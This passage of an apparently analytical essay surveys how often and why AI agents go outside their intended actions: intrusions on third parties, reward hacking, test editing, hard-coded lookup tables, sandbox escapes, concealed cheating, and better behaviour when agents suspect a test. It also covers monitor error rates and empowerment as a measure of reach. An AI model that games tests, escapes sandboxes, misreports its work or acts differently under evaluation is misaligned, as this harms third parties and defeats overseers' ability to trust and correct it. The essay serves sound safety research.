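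Findings published in September make the incident look less isolated. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that a wider review found other misaligned activity online during training and testing, and that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties. Some agents bypassed access controls or used exposed login details. Others posted unwanted material on websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", or sent training and test data to outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case the company has found. OpenAI first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

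The dozens of notifications show that OpenAI's agents affected outsiders in more than one set of circumstances. They don't establish a rate, and among millions of runs they could still reflect rare behaviour. The review was still under way as of 25 September.

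## What predicts that an agent will leave its designed action set

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 700 of them are known to have joined the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers have studied several factors that might make an agent more likely to leave its designed action set: the difficulty of the task, the model's training, how long it works, its capability, and what its instructions and environment allow.

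Most available measurements count all specification gaming, not just breakouts, so their percentages are better evidence of what makes breakouts more likely than of how common breakouts are.

### Harder tasks

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested the effect of difficulty directly. Thirteen models worked in a sandbox without internet access on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls (commands or other requests that an agent sends to its software). In one run, o3 noticed a grader data file that listed the identifiers and copied them in two calls.

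Each task has a standard and a hard variant. The hard ones have 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, while the available exploits are supposed to be the same. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. All 13 models exploited the hard variants more often, including these six:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
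|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to mean much individually. But if difficulty had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,192 experiments. That calculation treats the models as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since several come from the same company.

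It is less certain that the exploits stayed the same. The hard variants contain more decoys, which the paper elsewhere lists alongside cached answers as information an agent might misuse, so some of the increase may come from agents having more of this information to find. The exact percentages also look doubtful. Each model attempted ten instances of each six-step family of tasks, so a single exploit should amount to about 1.7 percent of a family's runs, yet the paper reports family rates as low as 0.3 percent. Either the samples were larger than reported, or the results were weighted in a way the paper doesn't explain.

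OpenAI found a much stronger association in its review of the July intrusion. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group, about 4.2 times its share of the test. The contrast with the other 700 tasks is greater still:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Per task, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as solved ones. This probably overstates the effect of difficulty itself. An agent that can solve its task submits an answer and stops, while one that can't may keep running for hours and so has more time to find a message board.

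Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, so any solution that passed had to violate the description. For instance, the description might imply that a function should return 2 while a test accepts only 3. They instructed agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent.

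Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original SWE-bench task was, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that an agent still has to understand the code to cheat, which takes longer on a complex task. The measure also counts only successful cheating, so agents may have tried just as often on the harder tasks but failed more.

This is consistent with Thaman's result. Honest work could never pass the altered tests, so the difficulty of the original task could affect only how hard it was to cheat. In Thaman's experiment, honest work became harder while the shortcuts stayed about as easy as before. Difficulty seems to encourage cheating when it makes the intended route harder than the alternatives.

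### Training

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of its runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in every family of tasks.

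This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on examples, which can teach a model to do what people ask. R1-Zero may exploit tasks more because reinforcement learning taught it to, because it never learned the habits that restrain V3, or both. For this reason, Thaman calls the comparison observational.

Thaman finds the same pattern in other companies' models. At OpenAI, the rate rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3, which relies much more on reasoning, but the two models also differ in age and capability. At Anthropic, the rate is zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thaman treats the older model as relying more on reasoning, but the difference could equally mean that Anthropic reduced the behaviour in its later model.

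*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers somewhat better comparisons. It tests four pairs of models in up to eight settings. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first one reasoning training. One setting asks the agent to summarise several articles but leaves one file empty, to test whether the agent invents a summary. In another, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count.

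Specification gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent of the original rate. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a different reasoning model from R1-Zero, was 56 percent. In Thaman's tests, R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's. The size of the effect depends heavily on which models and tests are compared, and because both differ here, these figures don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

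The smallest increase was between two versions of OLMo, an open model. The first version had already learned to imitate written reasoning, so this pair comes closest to isolating the effect of the later training. However, the first version learned from the outputs of R1 and another model trained by reinforcement learning, and may have picked up some of their habits. The later training also combined reinforcement learning with a second method.

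Exploit rates rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger rise in the coding settings fits the idea that models repeat kinds of behaviour that earned rewards, since their reinforcement learning included many maths and coding problems. But part of the increase may reflect skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models without the reasoning training sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat in complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file.

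Following one model through training avoids some of these problems. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They gave o3 assumptions about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training continued. Differences between model families can't explain that trend, but favouring what a grader rewards is very different from breaking into the grader.

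### Longer runs and more reasoning

A longer run gives an agent more chances to find and use an exploit. If each step carries the same independent chance p of an exploit, the chance of at least one in L steps is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented p of 2 percent, this gives 7.8 percent for four steps and 9.6 percent for five, a gradual rise.

Thaman found a less regular pattern after linking tasks into chains, where each step uses the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent can check its own work on the earlier steps, but from the fifth it can no longer be confident that honest work will pass.

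On this explanation, the jump has more to do with uncertainty than with length. Length may still have some effect, because chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates. At five steps, their average exploit rate was 2.3 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for the main tasks. But each model attempted just five chains of each length, according to the paper, so 8.1 percent across 13 models would be only about five chains out of 65.

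OpenAI varied how much its models could reason during ExploitGym, in some cases far beyond what its products allow. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. This doesn't show that thinking harder made them misbehave, because a larger reasoning budget also gives an agent more time to explore, fail repeatedly and come across messages from other agents.

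The effect was weaker in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' shorter tests. They compared high and low reasoning effort in six models. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the behaviour. The two Claude models gamed their tasks most often, or tied for most often, with reasoning switched off. More reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it can also give the model a chance to reconsider using it.

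Repeated failure also seems to make agents more likely to leave their designed action set. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on the version of SWE-bench with contradictory tests. On the unaltered tasks, it raised the pass rate from 80 to 83 percent. The persistence that helps agents finish ordinary tasks may also lead them to cheat when a task is impossible.

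### Capability

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models break the rules more often. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jain, who described Cursor's audit of coding tests, also links cheating to smarter models, though GPT models are a partial exception. In AISI's hacking tests, the rates for five models ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent and did not rise steadily from older to newer models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

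In Thaman's results, two models with nearly the same ability behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5 percent of tasks and o3 on 87.9 percent, but o3 exploited 11.8 percent of the standard tasks and Opus 4.5 exploited none.

One study appears to find that weaker models cheat more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while a hidden set of tests combined those features. The study measures reward hacking as

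Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly every model did well on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores needn't come from cheating. In one database task, agents wrote separate code for each feature. The code passed 100 percent of the visible tests but 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the features didn't work when a query combined them. Zhao and colleagues say that this wasn't deliberate reward hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare. *SpecBench* therefore mainly shows that weaker models write software that fits together badly. The same caution applies to its finding that the gap grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code among the runs with the largest gaps.

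In one of the rare exploits, an agent that had to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The program managing the search used only the visible score, so it chose the table. Much as with the evolved circuits, selection by score alone was enough to favour the exploit.

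Some of the disagreement about capability comes from conflating how often agents break out with how sophisticated their methods are. On the *ImpossibleBench* tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 54 percent. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 also wrote objects that compared equal to whatever value a test expected, code that changed its answer depending on how many times a test had called it, and code that detected particular tests. An evaluator could stop much of the Claude models' cheating by making the test files read-only, but would need other defences against GPT-5's other methods.

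Rogero concludes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do it more often. An agent can't exploit an unknown flaw in a package store, for example, unless it can find one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found several. Severe behaviour can also be concentrated in one model, as it was in AISI's July incident.

Greater capability can make an agent more or less likely to leave its designed action set. It helps the agent find exploits, but it also helps the agent do the task as intended, which leaves less reason to look for them. Which effect is stronger probably differs between tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness, yet in AISI's tests the same model cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4.

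### Instructions and environment

METR published an early comparison of prompts in June 2025, which Rogero reproduces:

| Added to the task's prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the intended methods | 95% |
| A plain request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, worded as a ban on reward hacking | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help fight Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

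All the figures are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per prompt, and the differences may be partly due to chance. Still, none of the wordings came close to solving the problem.

Zhong and colleagues found a much larger effect later that year. Their loosest prompt told agents to pass all the tests without modifying them, while the strictest told them to look for flawed tests and to stop and explain if they found any. On programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 1 to 92 percent depending on the prompt. The strictest prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent, and it didn't make a statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the original puzzles.

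The strict prompt may have worked better than METR's plain request not to cheat because it described the problem the agent would meet and how to handle it, although METR also used different tasks. The strict prompt reduced cheating much less on larger projects. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 66 percent of runs with a looser prompt and 54 percent with the strict one.

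Telling a model not to use a specific exploit can also help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models, for example, not to write code that recognised particular test cases. Such instructions reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. They nearly eliminated the false sales but had less effect on the flawed coding tests. They will probably work less well in practice, because builders can name only the exploits they have thought of.

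The largest reported reduction comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often models compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) from one of its products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100 compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no underlying rates. Its report says in one place that the harness is from ChatGPT and in another that it is from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness and prompt changed together, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

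The starting rate determines how reassuring such a reduction is. If, hypothetically, half of all runs compromised something under the research prompt, a hundredfold drop would still leave 1 in 200, or 100 runs out of 20,000.

Giving agents an acceptable way to stop sharply reduced cheating in some models. In *ImpossibleBench*, an option to hand a flawed task back to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a similar split when they let models skip or abandon impossible tasks. Models from OpenAI and xAI gamed the tasks much less, while the others gamed them about as much as before or slightly more.

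Builders can also make exploits harder to use, which is often called *hardening* the environment. Thaman tried four changes, first separately and then together.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random elements in file names or intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files for the agent to read | 4.1% |
| A protected grader with stricter rules for submissions | 3.8% |
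| All four | 0.8% |

If the four changes worked independently, multiplying their separate effects would give a rate of about 1.3 percent. The observed rate was a little lower, so the changes evidently don't all block the same exploits. The models' success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

Hardening an environment mainly changes what an agent can do. Removing the grader's answer file stops an agent from reading it, but doesn't make the agent less likely to read another one it finds. The fall to 0.8 percent is therefore good evidence about the hardened environment, but weak evidence about how the same models would behave in a less protected one.

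### When the outside route looks better

Much of this evidence fits a simple account, close to one that Thaman proposes: an agent goes outside its designed action set when doing so looks cheaper, or more likely to succeed, than the intended route. As an inequality, it takes the outside route if

p_out × V − c_out > p_in × V − c_in

V is the value of success to the agent, p_out and p_in are its estimates of the chance of success by each route, and c_out and c_in are the effort each route takes. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training that rewards success and discourages wasted effort could produce behaviour that roughly follows the same rule.

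Rearranging the terms gives

c_in − c_out > (p_in − p_out) × V

so the outside route can be worth taking even if it is less likely to work, provided it saves enough effort.

In the examples in the table below, success is worth 100 points and each tool call subtracts one. The 12 and 23 calls for honest work are Thaman's medians, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Intended route | Outside route | Choice |
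|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 0.9 × 100 − 12 = 78 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | Intended |
| Harder task | 0.6 × 100 − 23 = 37 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | Outside |
| Impossible task | 0 × 100 − 23 = −23 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 | Outside |
| Harder task, hardened environment | 0.6 × 100 − 23 = 37 | 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 | Intended |

The agent has a third option if it is given an acceptable way to stop, such as truthfully reporting that the task is impossible. If it values that report at 70 points and making it takes five calls, reporting has a net value of 65, which is more than the outside route is worth.

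The account explains why Thaman's harder tasks led to more exploits and why hardening reduced them. It also fits the jump at the fifth step, where agents lost the ability to check their own work and p_in presumably fell. A long run can have the same effect, because each failure gives the agent a reason to lower its estimate of p_in while it learns more about other routes. In *ImpossibleBench*, p_in was zero for every task, so whether agents cheated depended on how difficult cheating was. The account also fits the unnecessary lookups in Cursor's audit, since copying a published fix can take less effort than writing one, even when the agent is able to write it.

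### What the account fails to explain

The inequality doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 behaved so differently on the same tasks with nearly the same success rate. One could add a term r for an agent's reluctance to go out of bounds:

p_out × V − c_out − r > p_in × V − c_in

With an r of 30, the agent in the example would do the harder task as intended, because the intended route would be worth 37 and the outside route only 30. It would still take the outside route on the impossible task. The Claude 4.5 models showed a similar pattern, with no exploits on the standard tasks and a small number on the hard ones.

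But because r can take any value for any model, it can fit almost any result. To be useful, an r estimated from one test must predict the model's behaviour in another, and the evidence for that is poor. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 often retrieved published fixes in Cursor's audit but did nothing suspicious in Gui's tests.

Instructions in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour enormously, even though they don't make honest work easier or an exploit harder to carry out. The most likely reason is that they change what the agent counts as success. An agent that thinks its job is to pass the tests may value a forced pass at 100 points, while one that thinks its job is to follow the description may value it at nothing. Honest work and the exploit then need separate values of V, and researchers can't observe either directly. This still doesn't explain why METR's experiment found more reward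 hacking when the prompt asked for only the intended methods, if that difference was real.

The limited effect of an exit on Claude Opus 4.1 is also hard to explain with this account. Perhaps the model didn't value handing the task back, or didn't recognise that the task was impossible. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which it justified satisfying a contradictory test as a way to keep the software compatible with older versions. If it believed this, it may not have thought it was choosing between two routes. And if an Alibaba-linked agent really did start mining cryptocurrency by itself, the inequality doesn't explain why, since mining didn't help it complete a task.

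The Hugging Face attack could have been predicted only by someone who knew about the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer. An observer who knew the real drawbacks and chances of success of each option, but not those beliefs, would have expected the agents to submit the flags they could already produce.

A more direct test, which none of these studies included, would vary only the number of tool calls the outside route takes. Researchers could put the same answer file 2, 10 or 50 tool calls away from an agent's starting point in otherwise identical tasks. If the account is right, agents should use the file less often as it gets further away, and they should give up on it at a shorter distance on easy tasks than on hard ones.

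## Measuring how often agents go out of bounds

Rates reported so far range from a fraction of a percent to 100 percent, partly because models and tasks differ and partly because researchers count differently. In AISI's July 2026 incident, for example, Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21 percent of its runs and averaged 0.4 out-of-scope actions per run, and researchers could report either figure. A count of successful attacks would omit its failed attempt to get malicious code into a public project.

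Researchers first have to decide what is out of scope. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. AISI also counts shortcuts that no rule forbids, if they go beyond the task's scope and the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit" them. The wider definition includes exploits that nobody thought to ban, but it relies more on the labeller's view of what the designers intended. People can reasonably disagree about that, as Gui and Ludwig and colleagues did about fixes that a model remembers from training.

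### AISI's study of cheating

AISI's study covered capture-the-flag tests of five models, none of which had been told to cheat. A language model monitor read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and labelled both the run as a whole and individual actions. The main result is the share of runs in which the monitor found at least one attempt to cheat, whether or not the attempt worked.

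The Decoder gives the rates. The highest was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), followed by 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest was 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error for GPT-5.4 is

1.96 × √(0.141 × 0.859 / 475) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The true margins are likely to be wider, because runs on the same task tend to go the same way.

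The models also cheated in different ways. The GPT models mostly attacked systems other than the target and searched the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions more than any other model. The Claude models more often got around their sandbox restrictions. A single rate doesn't show these differences, and it counts a web search the same as an attack on AISI's own infrastructure, like the one in AISI's misconfigured test.

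AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more useful for detecting cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 percent of its cases.

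### Correcting for false alarms and misses

AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how much cheating it missed. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still have missed some cheating. But the rates are lower bounds only if the cheating runs the monitor missed outnumber the honest runs it wrongly flagged.

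Let p be the true share of runs with cheating, s the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The detected rate q is then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

AISI's account of the study doesn't include s or f, so the error rates in this table are invented. In this example, the monitor catches 80 percent of cheating runs.

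| Model | Detected rate | Corrected, no false alarms | Corrected, 2% false alarms | Corrected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 15.8% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |

With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, GPT-5.4 would have cheated in about 74 runs. The monitor would have caught 59 of them and wrongly flagged 8 honest runs, giving the 67 it reported. For Opus 4.7, missed cheating and false alarms would cancel out, and for Mythos Preview the detected rate would already be slightly too high. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, all five detected rates would be too high, and GPT-5.4 would cheat more than three times as often as Mythos Preview instead of 1.8 times. AISI's work on false alarms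 makes it plausible that the detected rates are lower bounds, but this is least certain for the models that cheat least.

The table also applies the same error rates to every model, which is doubtful. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor had less evidence about them. Seeing a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitor overlooked most of Mythos 5's harmful actions because the model referred to a simulation.

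People who check a monitor's labels can make the same mistake. In a test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an automated grader flagged some runs of Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The flags at first looked like false alarms because the model's description of its work sounded innocent. On closer inspection, the numbers in its code differed from the ones it claimed to have used.

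False alarms matter most when the behaviour is very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of 481 million transcripts. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents.

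This kind of correction cannot account for transcripts that the monitor never checked. Anthropic's earlier review missed the fourth incident because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set with internet access.

### Attempts per run

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a study from Alibaba, instead reports the average number of out-of-bounds attempts per run. Its agents receive a running application and have to write their own version of it. Four detectors flag attempts to reach outside networks, open protected files, take apart the installed application, or gain extra privileges. Every matching operation counts as an attempt, including repeats and operations that failed or were blocked.

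We can't tell from that average how many runs were affected. Suppose 100 runs contain 200 attempts, an average of two. Every agent might have made two attempts, or a single agent might have made all 200 by retrying a blocked connection, so the share of affected runs could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. An average below 1 does limit that share, because each affected run contains at least one attempt. For example, if the average is 0.3, at most 30 percent of runs were affected.

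Among the four models in this analysis, GLM-5.3 had the highest average in every category. It made 1.57 times as many network attempts per run as GPT-6 Astra, which came second in that category but made the fewest attempts on protected files. GLM-5.3 also took the most turns on four of the five platforms, which gave it more chances to trigger a detector. Attempts per 100 turns would be a fairer measure of its tendency to go out of bounds, while attempts per run are more useful to someone protecting the machines.

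A high count of attempts doesn't imply many successes. The study separately compared the agents' code with the original source on the four platforms where that was possible. Excluding standard phrases, the median overlap on each platform was below 0.1 percent of the original's lines, and no submission exceeded 3.2 percent. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, though an agent could have copied code and renamed things in it. The study doesn't combine the two results into one "integrity rate" because they cover different sets of runs.

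### Planted openings

Agents rarely come across a way out of bounds by chance, so researchers often plant one. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from two such tests. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside a weakened sandbox 39 percent of the time. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1 percent of the time.

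*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the other test, Siren. An agent gets a routine software task in one of 26 insecure sandboxes. Something that would help, such as a file, a password or an imitation internet service, is just outside the sandbox. The prompt doesn't permit the agent to leave, but may mention a deadline or the consequences of failure. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic separately counts trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use.

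How often agents appear to go out of bounds depends heavily on whether the count includes every time they reach outside their set of actions or only misaligned use. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use alone was 25.8 percent.

Anthropic cautions that these rates don't show how often agents escape in real use. Planting an opening guarantees that one exists and makes the agent much more likely than usual to find it, so the test mainly measures how often the agent then uses it. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that an agent in ordinary use finds an opening in one run in 10,000. If the models then behaved as they did in the first test, Mythos 5 would use outside material in about 39 runs per million and Mythos 5.2 in about 3.

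A more capable model may also find more ways to go out of bounds in ordinary use, so it could have more incidents than an older model even if it uses a smaller share of the ways it finds.

Even the chance that an agent takes a known opening varies with the prompt. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings from Siren changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, researchers would have to find out how often real prompts contain such wording and weight the scenarios to match.

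### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a planted opening as a trap. peralice tested this on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a test with an obvious trap, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". For the older Fable 5.1, the same change lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that was not a trap. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, suggests that a low rate of cheating on planted openings may partly reflect skill at recognising them.

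In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic made the link using tools that read the model's internal state. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

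Tests may overstate or understate how often agents go out of bounds in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it something false about the purpose made them substantially worse. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

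The two findings are compatible, because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the test measured. Planted openings could therefore understate the risk from a model that recognises the trap and overstate it for one that mistakes the trap for a challenge. This makes models harder to compare. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they suspect a test. The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is probably too large for suspicion alone to explain, but nobody has measured how much suspicion contributed.

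### The effect on estimates of ability

Miscounted cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

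| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the estimate moves so much. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if those runs are left out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. In those two cases, METR would need longer tasks to find out where success drops to half. Without enough of them, the estimate depends on extending a curve far beyond the data.

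Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, but Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved many of the tasks whose fixes it looked up. Counting it as success assumes the model could always have done so. Leaving the runs out assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but agents tend to cheat more on hard tasks, and METR lost all its data for several long, informative tasks.

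METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. A more direct check would be to rerun the affected tasks with the exploit removed, as Cursor did when it blocked access to the published fixes, and count how many the model can still solve.

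## Measuring how much an agent's actions can reach

A cheating rate measures how often agents went out of bounds, but not how far they could have gone. A sandbox with a low rate may have no way out, or it may have a large opening that no agent has noticed yet. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring three quantities separately. *Designed reach* is what an agent should be able to bring about with its designed action set. *Available reach* is what an agent could in principle bring about by using the environment's channels as well as possible. *Achieved reach* is what a particular agent does bring about.

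The designers of OpenAI's package store expected agents only to fetch software packages from it, but the store also gave them a message board and a way to reach the internet, which most agents are not known to have used.

### Counting outcomes in bits

The standard measure of available reach is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot, based on the idea that keeping one's options open usually helps. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent and the later state of its sensors as the message received. The more one could learn about the actions from the later sensor state, the more influence the actions had.

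*Mutual information* puts a number on this. If A is the sequence of n actions an agent takes and Y is the state n steps later, then

I(A; Y) = sum over all a and y of p(a) × p(y | a) × log₂ [p(y | a) / p(y)]

Here a is one possible sequence of actions and y is one possible later state. The probability that the agent chooses a is p(a), and the probability that a leads to y is p(y | a). The probability of y, averaged over everything the agent might do, is p(y). If the actions don't affect the later state, p(y | a) always equals p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

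Empowerment is the highest value that any way of choosing actions can produce:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because it is also the most information that someone can send through a noisy line. This capacity depends on how the environment responds, not on the agent's habits. Klyubin and colleagues write that empowerment quantifies "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does".

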